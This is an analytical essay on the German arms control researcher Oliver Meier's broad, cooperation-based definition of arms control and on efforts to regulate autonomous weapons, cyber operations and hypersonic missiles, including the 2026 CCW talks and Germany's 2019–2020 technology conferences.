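# Oliver Meier on arms control for emerging and disruptive technologies

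## Who Oliver Meier is and what he means by arms control

Oliver Meier is a German arms control researcher. Since at least 2013 he has asked whether arms control built on negotiated, verifiable treaties can cope with technologies that change fast and have both civilian and military uses. Arms control usually means agreements between states, often rivals, to limit their weapons. The best-known agreements date from the Cold War and the two decades after it, and most limited things an inspector could count.

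By 2013 several of those agreements were in trouble. In *Gibt es einen Formwandel der Rüstungskontrolle* (roughly, "Is arms control changing its form?"), a short essay in the German journal *S+F*, Meier (2013) first listed the setbacks. Russia had stopped implementing the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft on the continent. The treaty banning nuclear tests had still not entered into force, 17 years after negotiators finished it. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had been deadlocked since 1996. Missile defence, information technology and armed drones were entirely unregulated. Meier also listed successes. The United States and Russia had concluded a new nuclear treaty in 2010, large groups of states had banned landmines and cluster munitions, and the UN General Assembly had just approved a treaty on the arms trade. He wanted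 a concept of arms control that could cover both the setbacks and the successes.

Meier has spent his career working on arms control treaties and their verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *Oliver Meier, International Representative*, he worked from 1999 to 2002 at VERTIC, a London centre for research on verification. He then joined the staff of Uta Zapf, who chaired the German parliament's subcommittee on disarmament and arms control. From 2005 to 2013 he represented the Arms Control Association, a US organisation, while working as a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). He wrote the 2013 essay at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin, where he also served as deputy head of the international security division. He later returned to IFSH, where, according to LSE, he coordinated one project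 on deep nuclear cuts and another, CBWNet, on chemical and biological weapons. He now heads the disarmament programme at the European Leadership Network, a think tank whose *Oliver Meier* lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among his areas of expertise. This background shows in the essay, whose longest technical example concerns chemical plants.

### How a classic treaty works

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010 that expired in February 2026, is a good example. The parties first defined what they were limiting. A warhead on a deployed strategic missile counted whether it was nuclear or conventional, so a side that put a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile had to deploy one fewer warhead elsewhere, as Pifer notes in *US Military Advantages and the Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Next, the parties counted what they had and exchanged the data. Then they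 set limits, which Daase and Kuhn (2025) give in *The Foundations of Arms Control* as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers that carry them) and 800 launchers, deployed or not, for each side. Finally, they carried out inspections. The order matters because inspectors can't check a limit on something that hasn't been defined.

Checking that other parties are keeping an agreement is called verification. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, writing in the same journal forum as Meier, recalls that Soviet suspicion of inspectors at first blocked treaties. The first breakthrough came in the 1960s, when satellites let each side count the other's bombers, silos and missile submarines. Inspections on the ground became standard only under Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. Even good verification can't provide certainty, but it makes cheating harder. Daase and Kuhn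 point out that states accept intrusive inspections most readily when they already trust each other and so need inspections least.

Emerging and disruptive technologies are new or fast-changing ones, such as artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy, cyber tools and hypersonic missiles, that could change how wars are fought. Many are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For example, a modern chemical plant that can switch from one commercial product to another could in principle switch to making a weapon.

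Confidence-building measures make military activity easier for other states to understand, without necessarily limiting any weapon. European states, for instance, notify each other of large exercises and let observers watch them. Export controls are national licensing rules on the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge, and supplier states often coordinate them. Supplier states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to do this after India's 1974 test of a nuclear device made with materials it had promised to use peacefully.

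Soft law covers political declarations, principles and codes that guide states without legally binding them. The outstanding example dates from the end of the Cold War, when Presidents George H.W. Bush and Gorbachev made deep cuts in short-range nuclear forces through coordinated unilateral declarations. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, says this method avoided slow and difficult domestic ratification. The drawback is that nobody can demand compliance on legal grounds.

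Preventive arms control means limits agreed before a weapon or a military use of a technology is widely deployed. Such limits are rare, and Daase and Kuhn find only one surviving agreement that reasonably qualifies, the Outer Space Treaty, which keeps weapons of mass destruction out of space.

### The definition of 2013

Meier writes that arms control has centred since the 1960s on treaties that limit existing military capacity, and that this narrow idea no longer describes what states do. He defines it instead as "all forms of cooperative control of militarily relevant technologies, capabilities and capacities" (translated from German). Under this definition, a declaration or an action plan can qualify as well as a treaty. The definition also covers technologies as well as weapons, so control can begin in a factory or a laboratory. Meier also drops the assumption that only governments matter,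 since campaigners and companies now affect whether arms control succeeds.

This usage is not entirely new. Larsen and Smith (2024), in *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, recall that Hedley Bull, one of the founders of the field, counted any form of military restraint between potential enemies as arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, writing at the same time, defined its purposes as making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. The meaning narrowed later, when formal talks between Washington and Moscow came to dominate. Meier partly returns to the older usage, but his wording does not mention the potential enemies Bull had in mind.

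Meier divides arms control in the broad sense into three fields by aim. Classic arms control is meant to promote stability by regulating military potential. In a stable situation neither side gains by striking first, and agreed ceilings help keep it stable. Examples include New START and the CFE treaty. States destroyed about 70,000 pieces of equipment under the CFE treaty, according to Götz Neuneck, another contributor to the 2013 forum. Meier thought classic arms control was in crisis, mainly because agreements built on balance fit badly with American military dominance.

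Non-proliferation regimes aim to prevent the hostile use of sensitive technologies. Meier's main example is the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2013, its members had declared some 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed more than three quarters of them under international control. Meier has no separate field for disarmament, where the convention might otherwise belong. He focuses on the task that remains once the stockpiles are gone, which is monitoring an industry that could make new weapons.

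Humanitarian arms control tries to reduce the suffering that weapons cause. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines and the Oslo treaty of 2008 banned cluster munitions, both against the opposition of China, Russia and the United States. Campaigners had shifted the debate from military balance to injured civilians, which allowed willing states to go ahead without consensus. In the German essay, Meier limits humanitarian arms control to conflicts within states. He dropped that restriction in the revised English version, *The Changing Shape of Arms Control*, which appeared in the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The Future of Arms Control* (2014).

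He also claims that humanitarian treaties shape the conduct of states that never joined them, but his evidence is weak. He cites the international condemnation of Israel, which never signed the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions, for using these weapons in Lebanon in 2006. The treaty did not exist then, so the episode shows that a norm was forming before the treaty, but it cannot show the treaty's effect on states outside it. More recent events also weaken the claim. Daase and Kuhn report that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the landmine ban in 2025.

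The fields also overlap. Meier lists the post-First World War ban on the first use of chemical weapons as an early example of humanitarian arms control, but he places the convention that later abolished the weapons under non-proliferation. This overlap matters little if the fields are treated as purposes, since a single agreement can serve more than one.

### Why coercion stays outside

The most important word in the definition is "cooperative". Meier had just spent several years working on the coercive alternative. In January 2008 IFSH and the University of Munich held a workshop in Berlin on what the organisers called coercive arms control, the use of political, economic or military pressure to make particular states give up weapons or never acquire them. The programme, in the Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Rüstungskontrolle und Zwang*, presented this as a new paradigm that relied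 on "suspicion rather than trust, inequality rather than reciprocity". The papers grew into *Arms Control in the 21st Century* (2013), which Meier edited with the political scientist Christopher Daase.

The participants disagreed about whether anything fundamental had changed. According to Daase and Meier's introduction, some held that pressure had always been part of diplomacy and had merely intensified for a while. Others saw a trend that ran from Bill Clinton through George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Meier's chapter examined three arrangements from the Bush years, including the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led scheme for intercepting shipments of weapons materials, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to control such materials. He concluded that enthusiasts had generally exaggerated their effectiveness, though such tools could improve coordination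 or help to tighten national controls. He called the chapter "Non-Cooperative Arms Control", which is a contradiction in terms under the definition he adopted in the essay.

The essay was partly a response to this debate. Sabine Jaberg, who introduced the forum, observed that if forced disarmament counts as arms control, then so does the American war of 2003 to disarm Iraq. Meier left coercion out of his definition because, he argued, the long-term success of arms control depends on obligations that are voluntary, reciprocal and inclusive. He wrote that coercion can still play an important role in enforcing rules that states have agreed by consensus, provided that it is legitimate under international law, proportionate and effective.

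The 2003 Iraq war was clearly not arms control, because Iraq had consented to nothing and the United States had accepted no limit in return. The United States demanded disarmament and regime change, and went to war without a UN mandate. Mark Hibbs, writing in the same 2014 collection as Meier, notes that no one confirmed any nuclear weapons afterwards. The war also does not meet Meier's three conditions for enforcement.

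Iraq in 1991 is harder to classify. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors. Neuneck, a few pages after Meier, lists this resolution as an example of arms control, which is understandable because declarations, inspections and supervised destruction are ordinary arms control tools. Meier's English version excludes it, because enforced disarmament under an armistice or peace agreement is not arms control "in the context of this article". His definition depends on consent, regardless of whether the weapons were eliminated, so it leaves out a disarmament effort that achieved a good deal.

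The German text also explicitly places sanctions outside arms control. UN sanctions against North Korea could at most enforce a cooperative rule from outside. There is a case for separating sanctions from arms control, because sanctions depend on third states being willing to apply them. Daase and Meier suggest that the sanctions on Iraq lost their effectiveness in the late 1990s as the Iraqi government drew attention to civilian suffering and other countries began to question the policy.

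The most troublesome case is Syria, which Meier added himself. In the English version, he reports that Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 "as a result of international pressure", after the massive use of chemical weapons there that August. Syria formally consented and took on the same obligations as every other member, although it had very little choice. Meier counts the accession as progress for the convention. That seems right, but it means voluntariness has to be a matter of degree. Export controls raise a similar difficulty, because the suppliers cooperate with each other while the buyers may have agreed to nothing. Meier does not specify whose cooperation the definition requires.

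His co-editor never adopted his view. Daase and Kuhn still treat coercion as a branch of arms control and count the North Korea sanctions and the 2003 Iraq war as examples, though they warn that coercive measures without a proper legal basis can undermine stability and tend to provoke resistance. Larsen and Smith are closer to Meier. They hold that all arms control presupposes a common interest and some form of joint action, and they regard coercive disarmament as a historical exception. An earlier American textbook, *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009), had broadened the term to include counterproliferation, which can involve sabotage and air strikes.

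Much of this disagreement is about what to call "arms control". Meier and Daase agree that coercion sometimes has a place and often backfires. Meier's stated reason for his usage is that only voluntary arrangements last, but someone could accept that and still call a bombing raid a bad kind of arms control. Jaberg's point about Iraq is a better argument for Meier's usage. A government that can call an invasion "arms control" benefits from the good reputation of a practice built on mutual restraint.

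### How much the word can hold

A broad definition of arms control appeals to anyone interested in new technology because counting and capping won't work for software. If arms control means cooperative control of whatever is militarily relevant, one can ask which kind of control suits which technology, and consider notifications, export licences and codes of conduct. The definition also includes actors whom a treaty-centred account tends to miss, such as landmine campaigners or the firms that run chemical plants.

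The danger is that "militarily relevant technologies" covers a great deal, including computer chips, machine tools and most of microbiology. Under the 2013 wording, even an international safety standard for laboratories counts as arms control, because it is a form of cooperative control over a technology with military uses. A definition this broad can also make arms control look healthier, because it includes more successes. Meier opens by asking whether arms control is in crisis and ends by finding no cause for gloom, and a reader may suspect that the definition helped him reach that conclusion. The suspicion is only partly fair, because some of his good news, such as New START and the European states that still kept within the CFE ceilings, would count under even the narrowest definition.

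The three fields somewhat limit what counts as arms control, since each has a purpose. A laboratory standard would count if it was written to keep pathogens away from weapons programmes, but not if it was written to protect staff from infection. Meier does not spell out such a test, and a three-page essay may not be the place for it. Daase and Kuhn report a narrower definition that they think most scholars would accept: cooperation between potential adversaries that makes war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. This definition excludes the staff safety standard. It would also be hard to reconcile with parts of Meier's humanitarian field, such as the mine ban, because the states that signed it were mostly not each other's enemies.

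The definition can also be criticized as too narrow. Erhard Forndran, a political scientist and another contributor to the forum, refused to tie arms control to cooperation because a state can also promote stability by acting alone. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons unilaterally around 1990, without signing any agreement beforehand, and it is not clear where that would fit in Meier's scheme.

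## Why treaties fit new technologies badly, and what Meier would add to them

Meier's 2013 case against relying on treaties alone starts with military spending. According to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures Meier cites, the United States accounted for about 40 percent of world military spending in 2011. Between 2000 and 2009, NATO's European members outspent Russia by 7 to 1, or by 19 to 1 with the United States included. A treaty built on balance requires both sides to accept similar limits. A side that is so far ahead has little reason to sign, because it would have to give up a great deal while its rival gave up almost nothing.

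The gap was widest in missile defence and long-range precision weapons, and weaker states responded in other fields. China, with 8.2 percent of world spending, invested in cyber warfare. Russia, with 4.1 percent, played up its nuclear weapons because they symbolised parity with the United States, though Meier considered them largely irrelevant militarily. He saw better prospects for classic arms control in South Asia and the Middle East, where neighbours still armed against each other. But he warned that the lessons of the Cold War came from a contest between two blocs, while these regions have more than two parties.

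His next premise is that technology and production spread, and his example is the chemical industry. By 2013, more than 5,000 modern plants were flexible enough to be well suited to misuse. Most were in emerging economies, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention barely visited them. China and India feared the burden of extra inspections and pointed to the existing rules, which members can change only by consensus. New processes also made it possible to produce novel agents that the verification system only partly covered. So a treaty can have inspectors and a good record of destroying stockpiles and still fall behind the industry it regulates, because any member can block changes to the rules.

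From all this Meier concludes that a legally binding, verifiable treaty is not always the most promising way for states to regulate something together. He offers four building blocks for modern arms control:

- The militarily strongest states have to come to see restraint in modern weapons technology as being in their own enlightened self-interest.
- Classic arms control remains important, but states should use other models where a binding and verifiable treaty is less promising.
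- Non-proliferation efforts should use new technologies for monitoring and bring in new actors, such as private companies.
- States should strengthen the norms that arms control agreements set for developing, producing, transferring and using weapons.

Meier gives each of these a single sentence, and the appeal to self-interest is the least convincing. By his account, limits based on balance failed because the United States was so far ahead, but he does not explain what would persuade it that restraint is in its interest. A more cynical view is that arms control is a form of competition, in which each state tries to limit its rival's strengths and keep its own out of the negotiations.

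### What inspectors can count

The nuclear agreements of May 1972 are a good test of both views. Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher whose article follows Meier's in the 2013 forum, attacked them at the time in a book called *Aufrüstung durch Rüstungskontrolle* ("Rearmament through arms control"). The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles and missile defences but deliberately left out a new technology that let one missile carry several warheads. Both main agreements expressly allowed modernisation and replacement. Within the caps, both countries replaced old missiles with new ones that carried three warheads at first and later as many as sixteen. Senghaas calls this a licence under international law for qualitative rearmament and thinks it intensified the arms race.

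The United States was ahead in missiles with multiple warheads when it kept them out of its 1972 arms control deal with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had them within a few years, so the American advantage was brief and both sides ended up facing far more warheads. This supports Meier's claim about enlightened self-interest better than anything in his essay.

Senghaas says the value of arms control must be judged case by case, on the evidence. His criticism applies most directly to treaties that limit numbers, whereas Meier also wants to control technologies. But a looser instrument could have the same defect. For example, a code of conduct that permits "responsible" use of a weapon may make that weapon easier to buy.

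Meier's essay says little about why new weapons are hard to count. The political scientist Frank Sauer explains the problem more fully in *Conventional arms control and emerging technologies* (2020), a Metis study from the Bundeswehr University Munich. He asks what happens to verification by counting when a weapon's quality matters more than its quantity, and the answer differs by technology.

Hypersonic glide vehicles are the easier case. They ride up on a rocket, then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. Ballistic missile warheads have long reached Mach 20, so the speed is not new. But a defender can't tell for quite some time where the vehicle is heading or whether its warhead is nuclear, and a state that fears a nuclear strike on its own arsenal has a strong incentive to retaliate at once. Still, gliders are physical objects, and existing treaties simply didn't cover them.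 Sauer considers a multilateral moratorium on tests ambitious but easy to verify.

Autonomy is much harder because it is mainly software. An inspector can count twenty drones but can't see whether they can operate as a swarm or find and attack targets without a human. According to Metis, the degree of human control may depend on as little as a click in the user interface. Much of the technology also comes from civilian industry. Sauer therefore wants states to agree on rules of conduct first and deal with hardware later, if at all. He thinks banning a technology outright is usually neither practicable nor desirable.

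Sauer gives chemical and biological weapons as examples of uncountable things that states have already regulated. The treaties on them ban agents by hostile purpose rather than by a fixed list, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so they cover newly invented agents from the start. This keeps the definitions from going out of date, but it doesn't solve verification, because inspectors can't observe purpose any better than they can observe code. Meier's example of chemical plants shows how much such a treaty can leave unmonitored.

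### Norms, notifications, licences and restraint

If states can't count a capability, they can still agree on what nobody should do with it. Meier's model is the pair of bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states concluded without waiting for the great powers. In *Für eine umfassende, globale und aktive Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollpolitik* ("For a comprehensive, global and active disarmament and arms control policy", November 2022), Meier, Brzoska and eight colleagues point out that the United States announced in June 2022 that it would follow important principles of the landmine treaty without joining it. This is better evidence of a treaty's influence on outsiders than the Lebanon case Meier used in 2013, though the next president can easily reverse such a policy. The withdrawals of 2025 show that even members can leave when they feel threatened.

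Norms have done worse in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of government experts drew up UN norms of responsible behaviour, which the General Assembly endorsed, including one that states should not use cyberattacks to damage critical infrastructure. Fichtlscherer, Fuhrhop and colleagues (2021), in *Rüstungskontrolle für die nächste Bundesregierung* ("Arms control for the next federal government"), list repeated breaches, including attacks on power supplies in the United States, Russia and Ukraine and on industrial control systems in Saudi Arabia. The thirteen IFSH researchers who signed the report's joint foreword and recommendations, Meier among them, want Germany to condemn such attacks more consistently, whoever is responsible. That requires knowing who carried out an attack, and attackers can often plausibly deny responsibility. Mischa Hansel and Jantje Silomon, who wrote the cyber chapter,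 propose a transnational committee of independent research institutes to identify the attackers.

Confidence-building measures are less demanding than treaties, and states can adopt them without defining a weapon precisely. For hypersonic gliders, Metis suggests that states announce tests in advance, exchange flight data and declare which type of warhead they use. States can also publish how they think international law applies to their cyber operations, as Germany did in 2021.

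States can follow such measures to the letter and still hide what matters. In his chapter of the 2021 report, Alexander Graef describes how Russia used gaps in the Vienna Document, the agreement under which European states notify each other of military exercises, to keep large strategic exercises and snap readiness checks away from observers. Russia had also refused since 2014 to modernise the document. There was a smaller problem in Germany, where, as Hansel and Silomon note, a 2021 law left the federal office for information security free to hold back software flaws it discovered instead of reporting them all to the manufacturers. Other states could reasonably wonder how the office intended to use the flaws it held back.

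Export controls depend on having few suppliers and on goods that customs officers can stop. Meier's figures on chemical plants already showed the first condition weakening, since former buyers had become producers. The second is hard to meet for AI, which, as Meier pointed out in 2024, is intangible and so spreads despite controls on supply. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy it. The advanced chips that train such models are physical goods from a small number of firms, so licensing still has some effect on them.

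New technology can also help with monitoring, as Meier hoped in his third building block. Sauer reports that machine learning can pick out export-controlled components in images, and that by 2020 commercial satellites could photograph any place on earth up to twice a day. These tools are more useful for monitoring missile sites than software, because they help most with things that are visible from outside.

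That leaves national restraint, where one state holds back and hopes that others follow. The 2021 report, which has thirteen authors, recommends that Germany forgo especially destabilising technologies, at least until international rules exist. Its authors are wary of "hack-backs", in which a state breaks into foreign networks to stop an attack. Hack-backs often require a state to keep software flaws secret, and the other side may mistake them for the start of an attack. The joint recommendations don't rule out hack-backs, but would require a standing parliamentary subcommittee to authorise each one.

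Meier and colleagues took this further in 2022, arguing that codes for cyber operations and autonomous weapons must not merely impose restraint on others, and that Germany has to say which military options it would give up itself. This is a fair demand, and it would make German diplomacy more credible. But they don't name any capability Germany should offer to give up. Also, Meier's 2013 building block was about the militarily strongest states, and Germany is not one of them. If Germany gives up hack-backs, Russia and the United States lose nothing by continuing to use them.

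### Why he still wants treaties

Meier never gave up on binding law, which isn't surprising given these weaknesses. Fichtlscherer and colleagues begin their joint recommendations with a legally binding agreement on autonomy in weapons. They also want states to write the principle of "meaningful human control" into international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Meier endorsed these positions but did not write the detailed case for them, as his own chapter is about the nuclear agreement with Iran.

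In her chapter on autonomy, Elvira Rosert recounts how states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tried for years to define the term and failed. The non-governmental organisation Article 36 then introduced the idea of meaningful human control, which shifted attention from the machine to the decisions that people must keep for themselves. In 2019 states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of weapons. Rosert accepts that such soft law can be a first step towards a norm, but she doesn't think it is enough to hold back a technology with such obvious military attractions. She cites research showing that states comply more readily with norms in treaties, including treaties they haven't joined.

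Rosert's proposal has two parts. The first is an abstract rule that humans must control the selection and attack of targets, to be placed in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble of the CCW. The second is a separate agreement that spells out how people and systems should interact at each stage. This largely avoids the counting problem, since the rule applies to conduct and covers any weapon, however it is built, but it doesn't make cheating any easier to detect. Rosert in effect assumes that a binding rule is worth having even when compliance is hard to verify, as it always has been with the laws of war.

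This differs considerably from Meier's 2013 statement that a treaty both binding and verifiable is not always the best model, but it doesn't contradict it. A rule that is binding but hard to verify is one alternative to such a treaty. "Treaties or soft law" is therefore too simple a description of his choice.

The cyber proposals show the same mixture. In the foreword, the thirteen authors call for a ban on cyber operations against command systems linked to nuclear weapons, and describe this as preventive arms control. The danger is that a state that finds an intruder in these systems may believe someone is about to disarm it. Hansel and Silomon explain that existing rules leave a gap, because the UN norms apply only in peacetime and such an operation might be lawful in war. Yet they recommend that Germany press NATO to renounce these operations unilaterally. NATO could do that without Russia's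 consent, but Russia would have no way to check that NATO was keeping its word.

The thirteen authors also address the obstacle that Meier identified in the chemical weapons regime. They want the CCW to keep consensus as a political goal but make decisions by majority. Rosert suggests a two-thirds majority, which would be a less radical break and would still signal strong agreement.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the order of priorities. In 2013 Meier had described tensions in Europe as so low that nearly every state kept within the old ceilings on conventional forces, even without a legal obligation. Nine years later, Meier and colleagues wanted to remove the ability of all European states to launch surprise attacks, a traditional aim of arms control. They also called for a successor to New START and said that any agreement to end the war would need arms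 control to support it. They argue that deterrence alone carries too many risks. On new technologies, they want the German government to assess the consequences for arms control whenever it buys weapons, and the EU's defence fund to support new projects only alongside arms control initiatives. They concede that keeping NATO together will probably mean tolerating some weapons decisions that violate their own principles.

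### The talks on autonomous weapons in 2026

The CCW best shows how these ideas have fared. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair developed a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

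A review conference in November 2026 was to decide what came next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

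They didn't get it. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, traces how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By two in the morning the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. States now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and they have not settled its legal status. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded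 that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Meier's complaint about consensus looks stronger after this. The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority would be 86. If the 98 states on the campaign's list are all parties, Rosert's voting rule would have produced a mandate for a treaty. But Russia held up even the agenda on the first day, so it seems very unlikely to let the others adopt a rule that abolishes its veto.

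Other parts of his case look weaker. In 2013 Meier blamed the trouble with classic arms control on the dominance of one country, but in Geneva the most stubborn opponent was Russia, which he had described as far behind. A less binding text didn't bring agreement much closer either. Russia kept objecting after the text stopped promising a treaty, so it apparently opposed the content as well as the legal form. Perhaps it feared that any talk of prohibitions would lead to a treaty later. Either way, a less binding instrument doesn't help much if states don't want the restriction.

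The chance for preventive arms control is shrinking but hasn't gone, though some people think regulation is coming too late. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale. Late rules can still be worth having. States banned chemical weapons and landmines decades after armies had used them in large numbers.

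Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem must now negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. Meier and his co-authors had hoped in 2021 to avoid this choice. They wanted multilateral rules without releasing unwilling great powers from their responsibility. A treaty outside the CCW would probably begin without Russia or the United States. It would also be harder to run than the landmine treaty, because a government can show others that it has destroyed its mines but has no comparable way to show that it is keeping humans in control of its drones.

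## The German Foreign Office's technology initiative and Meier's view of it

By 2021 the German government had spent more than two years looking for rules on new weapons that the great powers might accept. The effort began in autumn 2018, when President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The 1987 treaty had eliminated American and Soviet land-based medium-range missiles, and the United States accused Russia of violating it. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, wanted to save the treaty but didn't think that would be enough. In *We need to talk about disarmament*, Maas (2018) pointed to nuclear-capable Russian missiles in Kaliningrad. The treaty didn't cover them because of their range, yet they could reach large parts of the European Union within minutes.

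Maas wanted serious talks between Americans, Europeans and Russians, a transparency regime for missiles, more openness from China, and rules that keep pace with new weapons. He promised an international conference in Berlin to make progress on the rules. Two days later he told the German parliament that autonomous weapons "need to be prohibited worldwide" (Maas (2018), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*). Six weeks after Trump's announcement, the broadcaster DW reported that nobody outside the ministry knew any concrete details of the plan.

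### The Berlin conference of 2019

The Foreign Office held the conference, "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control," on 15 March 2019. About 450 diplomats and experts attended, according to SHR Monitor. Four research institutes each took charge of one technology, according to SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute. SIPRI covered biotechnology, the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris covered missiles, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London covered cyber tools, and SWP, Meier's former institute in Berlin, covered autonomous weapons.

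Maas (2019), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, began with the chemist Fritz Haber, whose work on ammonia led to artificial fertiliser and who later helped the German army use poison gas. States prohibited gas warfare only in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died from it. Maas concluded that rules almost always come too late, which is the basic argument for preventive arms control. He then made one proposal for each technology:

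- On autonomous weapons, states should establish internationally that humans must keep effective control of all lethal weapons, as a major step towards a global ban. Maas feared "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict automatically.
- On missiles, the experts in the room could form the core of a permanent international dialogue.
- On cyber operations, states should start where their interests plainly coincide, since no country wants attacks on world trade, banking or aviation.
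- On biotechnology, the Biological Weapons Convention should get a permanent body of experts to identify risks and advise governments.

Only the first proposal was for a ban. The others called for a forum, norms of behaviour and scientific advice. This is close to the mix of instruments Meier had recommended in 2013, although nothing suggests that Maas got the idea from him.

Maas also issued a political declaration with the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministers, Margot Wallström and Stef Blok. Jaura (2019) quotes its main points in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*. The ministers promised to strengthen existing agreements and urged Russia to return to the INF Treaty before August. On new technologies, they wanted to analyse the effects, identify where new rules were needed, and encourage ethical standards in science and industry, but they did not commit their governments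 to any particular rule.

Campaigners had expected more. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) notes that the German governing parties had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons in their 2013 and 2018 coalition agreements. In September 2018, Maas had asked for support for an "initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!" In Berlin he called for new rules but did not explicitly propose negotiating a treaty. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, told reporters that "you cannot lead from the rear." Reuters reported that Maas was pushing a non-binding declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban.

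Maas's wish to keep the great powers involved explains this caution better than pressure from German industry does. The main industry association, whose members include the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, had itself urged the government to work for a treaty. In September 2019 France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed another declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) welcomed it as a step towards an "inevitable treaty" but called on the same governments to start negotiating one. Russia's resistance in Geneva in November 2026 counts against Maas's approach, but an earlier push for a ban might not have won Moscow over either.

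### The second conference and its results

The next conference took place online on 5 and 6 November 2020 because of the pandemic. More than 1,000 people took part, and Maas spoke from quarantine at home. At a session on military AI with over 200 participants, speakers from NATO, Airbus and the Red Cross, among others, discussed which familiar arms control tools might still work (SIPRI (2020)). Moritz Kütt and Alexander Graef of IFSH ran a session on how new technology could help arms control. They looked at commercial satellite images, volunteers who help analyse monitoring data, and open-source software that all parties can inspect, according to IFSH's *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*. Meier had called for this use of technology in 2013, but here his colleagues worked on it.

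In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*, Maas (2020) gave his own list of results. The Missile Dialogue Initiative now existed as a forum for officials and experts, Germany had contributed to the 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, and Germany and its European partners had set up EU sanctions against those who carry out cyberattacks. Maas did not list the expert body for the Biological Weapons Convention, and he no longer mentioned a ban on autonomous weapons.

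Maas and his Czech, Dutch, Finnish and Swedish colleagues proposed that the EU begin a "strategic process" on the responsible military use of new technologies and work out a common understanding of future conflict. This was a more modest aim than the ban Maas had supported in 2018, because "responsible use" implies that armed forces will use the technology.

The cyber sanctions are the toughest item on his list, but sanctions don't count as arms control under Meier's 2013 definition. By that definition, the initiative's arms control results at the end of 2020 were a contribution to some non-binding principles and a forum for discussing missiles. That is some progress for twenty months, and Cold War treaties often took longer, but it is much less than Maas's warning about rules that come too late seems to require.

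### The research project in Hamburg

The ministry also funded research. Its largest grant went to IFSH for a project on arms control and new technologies that began in January 2019 and was due to end in December 2022. IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021) puts the ministry's contribution at €3,976,138 and calls the project the largest ever funded in German arms control research. The ministry wanted to rebuild a field that had been shrinking for years as researchers retired and money ran out. More than 150 people applied for the first eight research posts.

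Despite its title, only one of the project's four strands dealt with emerging technologies and preventive arms control. The other three dealt with nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms control, and the European security order. In the technology strand, Neil Renic studied when states should regulate a new weapon and compared past cases such as blinding lasers, while Christian Alwardt examined how armed forces use AI.

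The review lists Meier among the project's research staff from 1 November 2019, but places him in the strand on weapons of mass destruction, where he added expertise on chemical weapons. He won a separate grant from a peace research foundation to study how states can punish the use of such weapons, and planned work with Kütt on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. So his employment there doesn't make him one of the project's specialists on AI or autonomy.

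The project staff wrote the review themselves in May 2021, for an evaluation the ministry had started. By their count, they had produced 72 academic publications, against a target of six to eight a year, and given 152 interviews and background talks to journalists. These numbers don't measure whether the team's work changed any policy.

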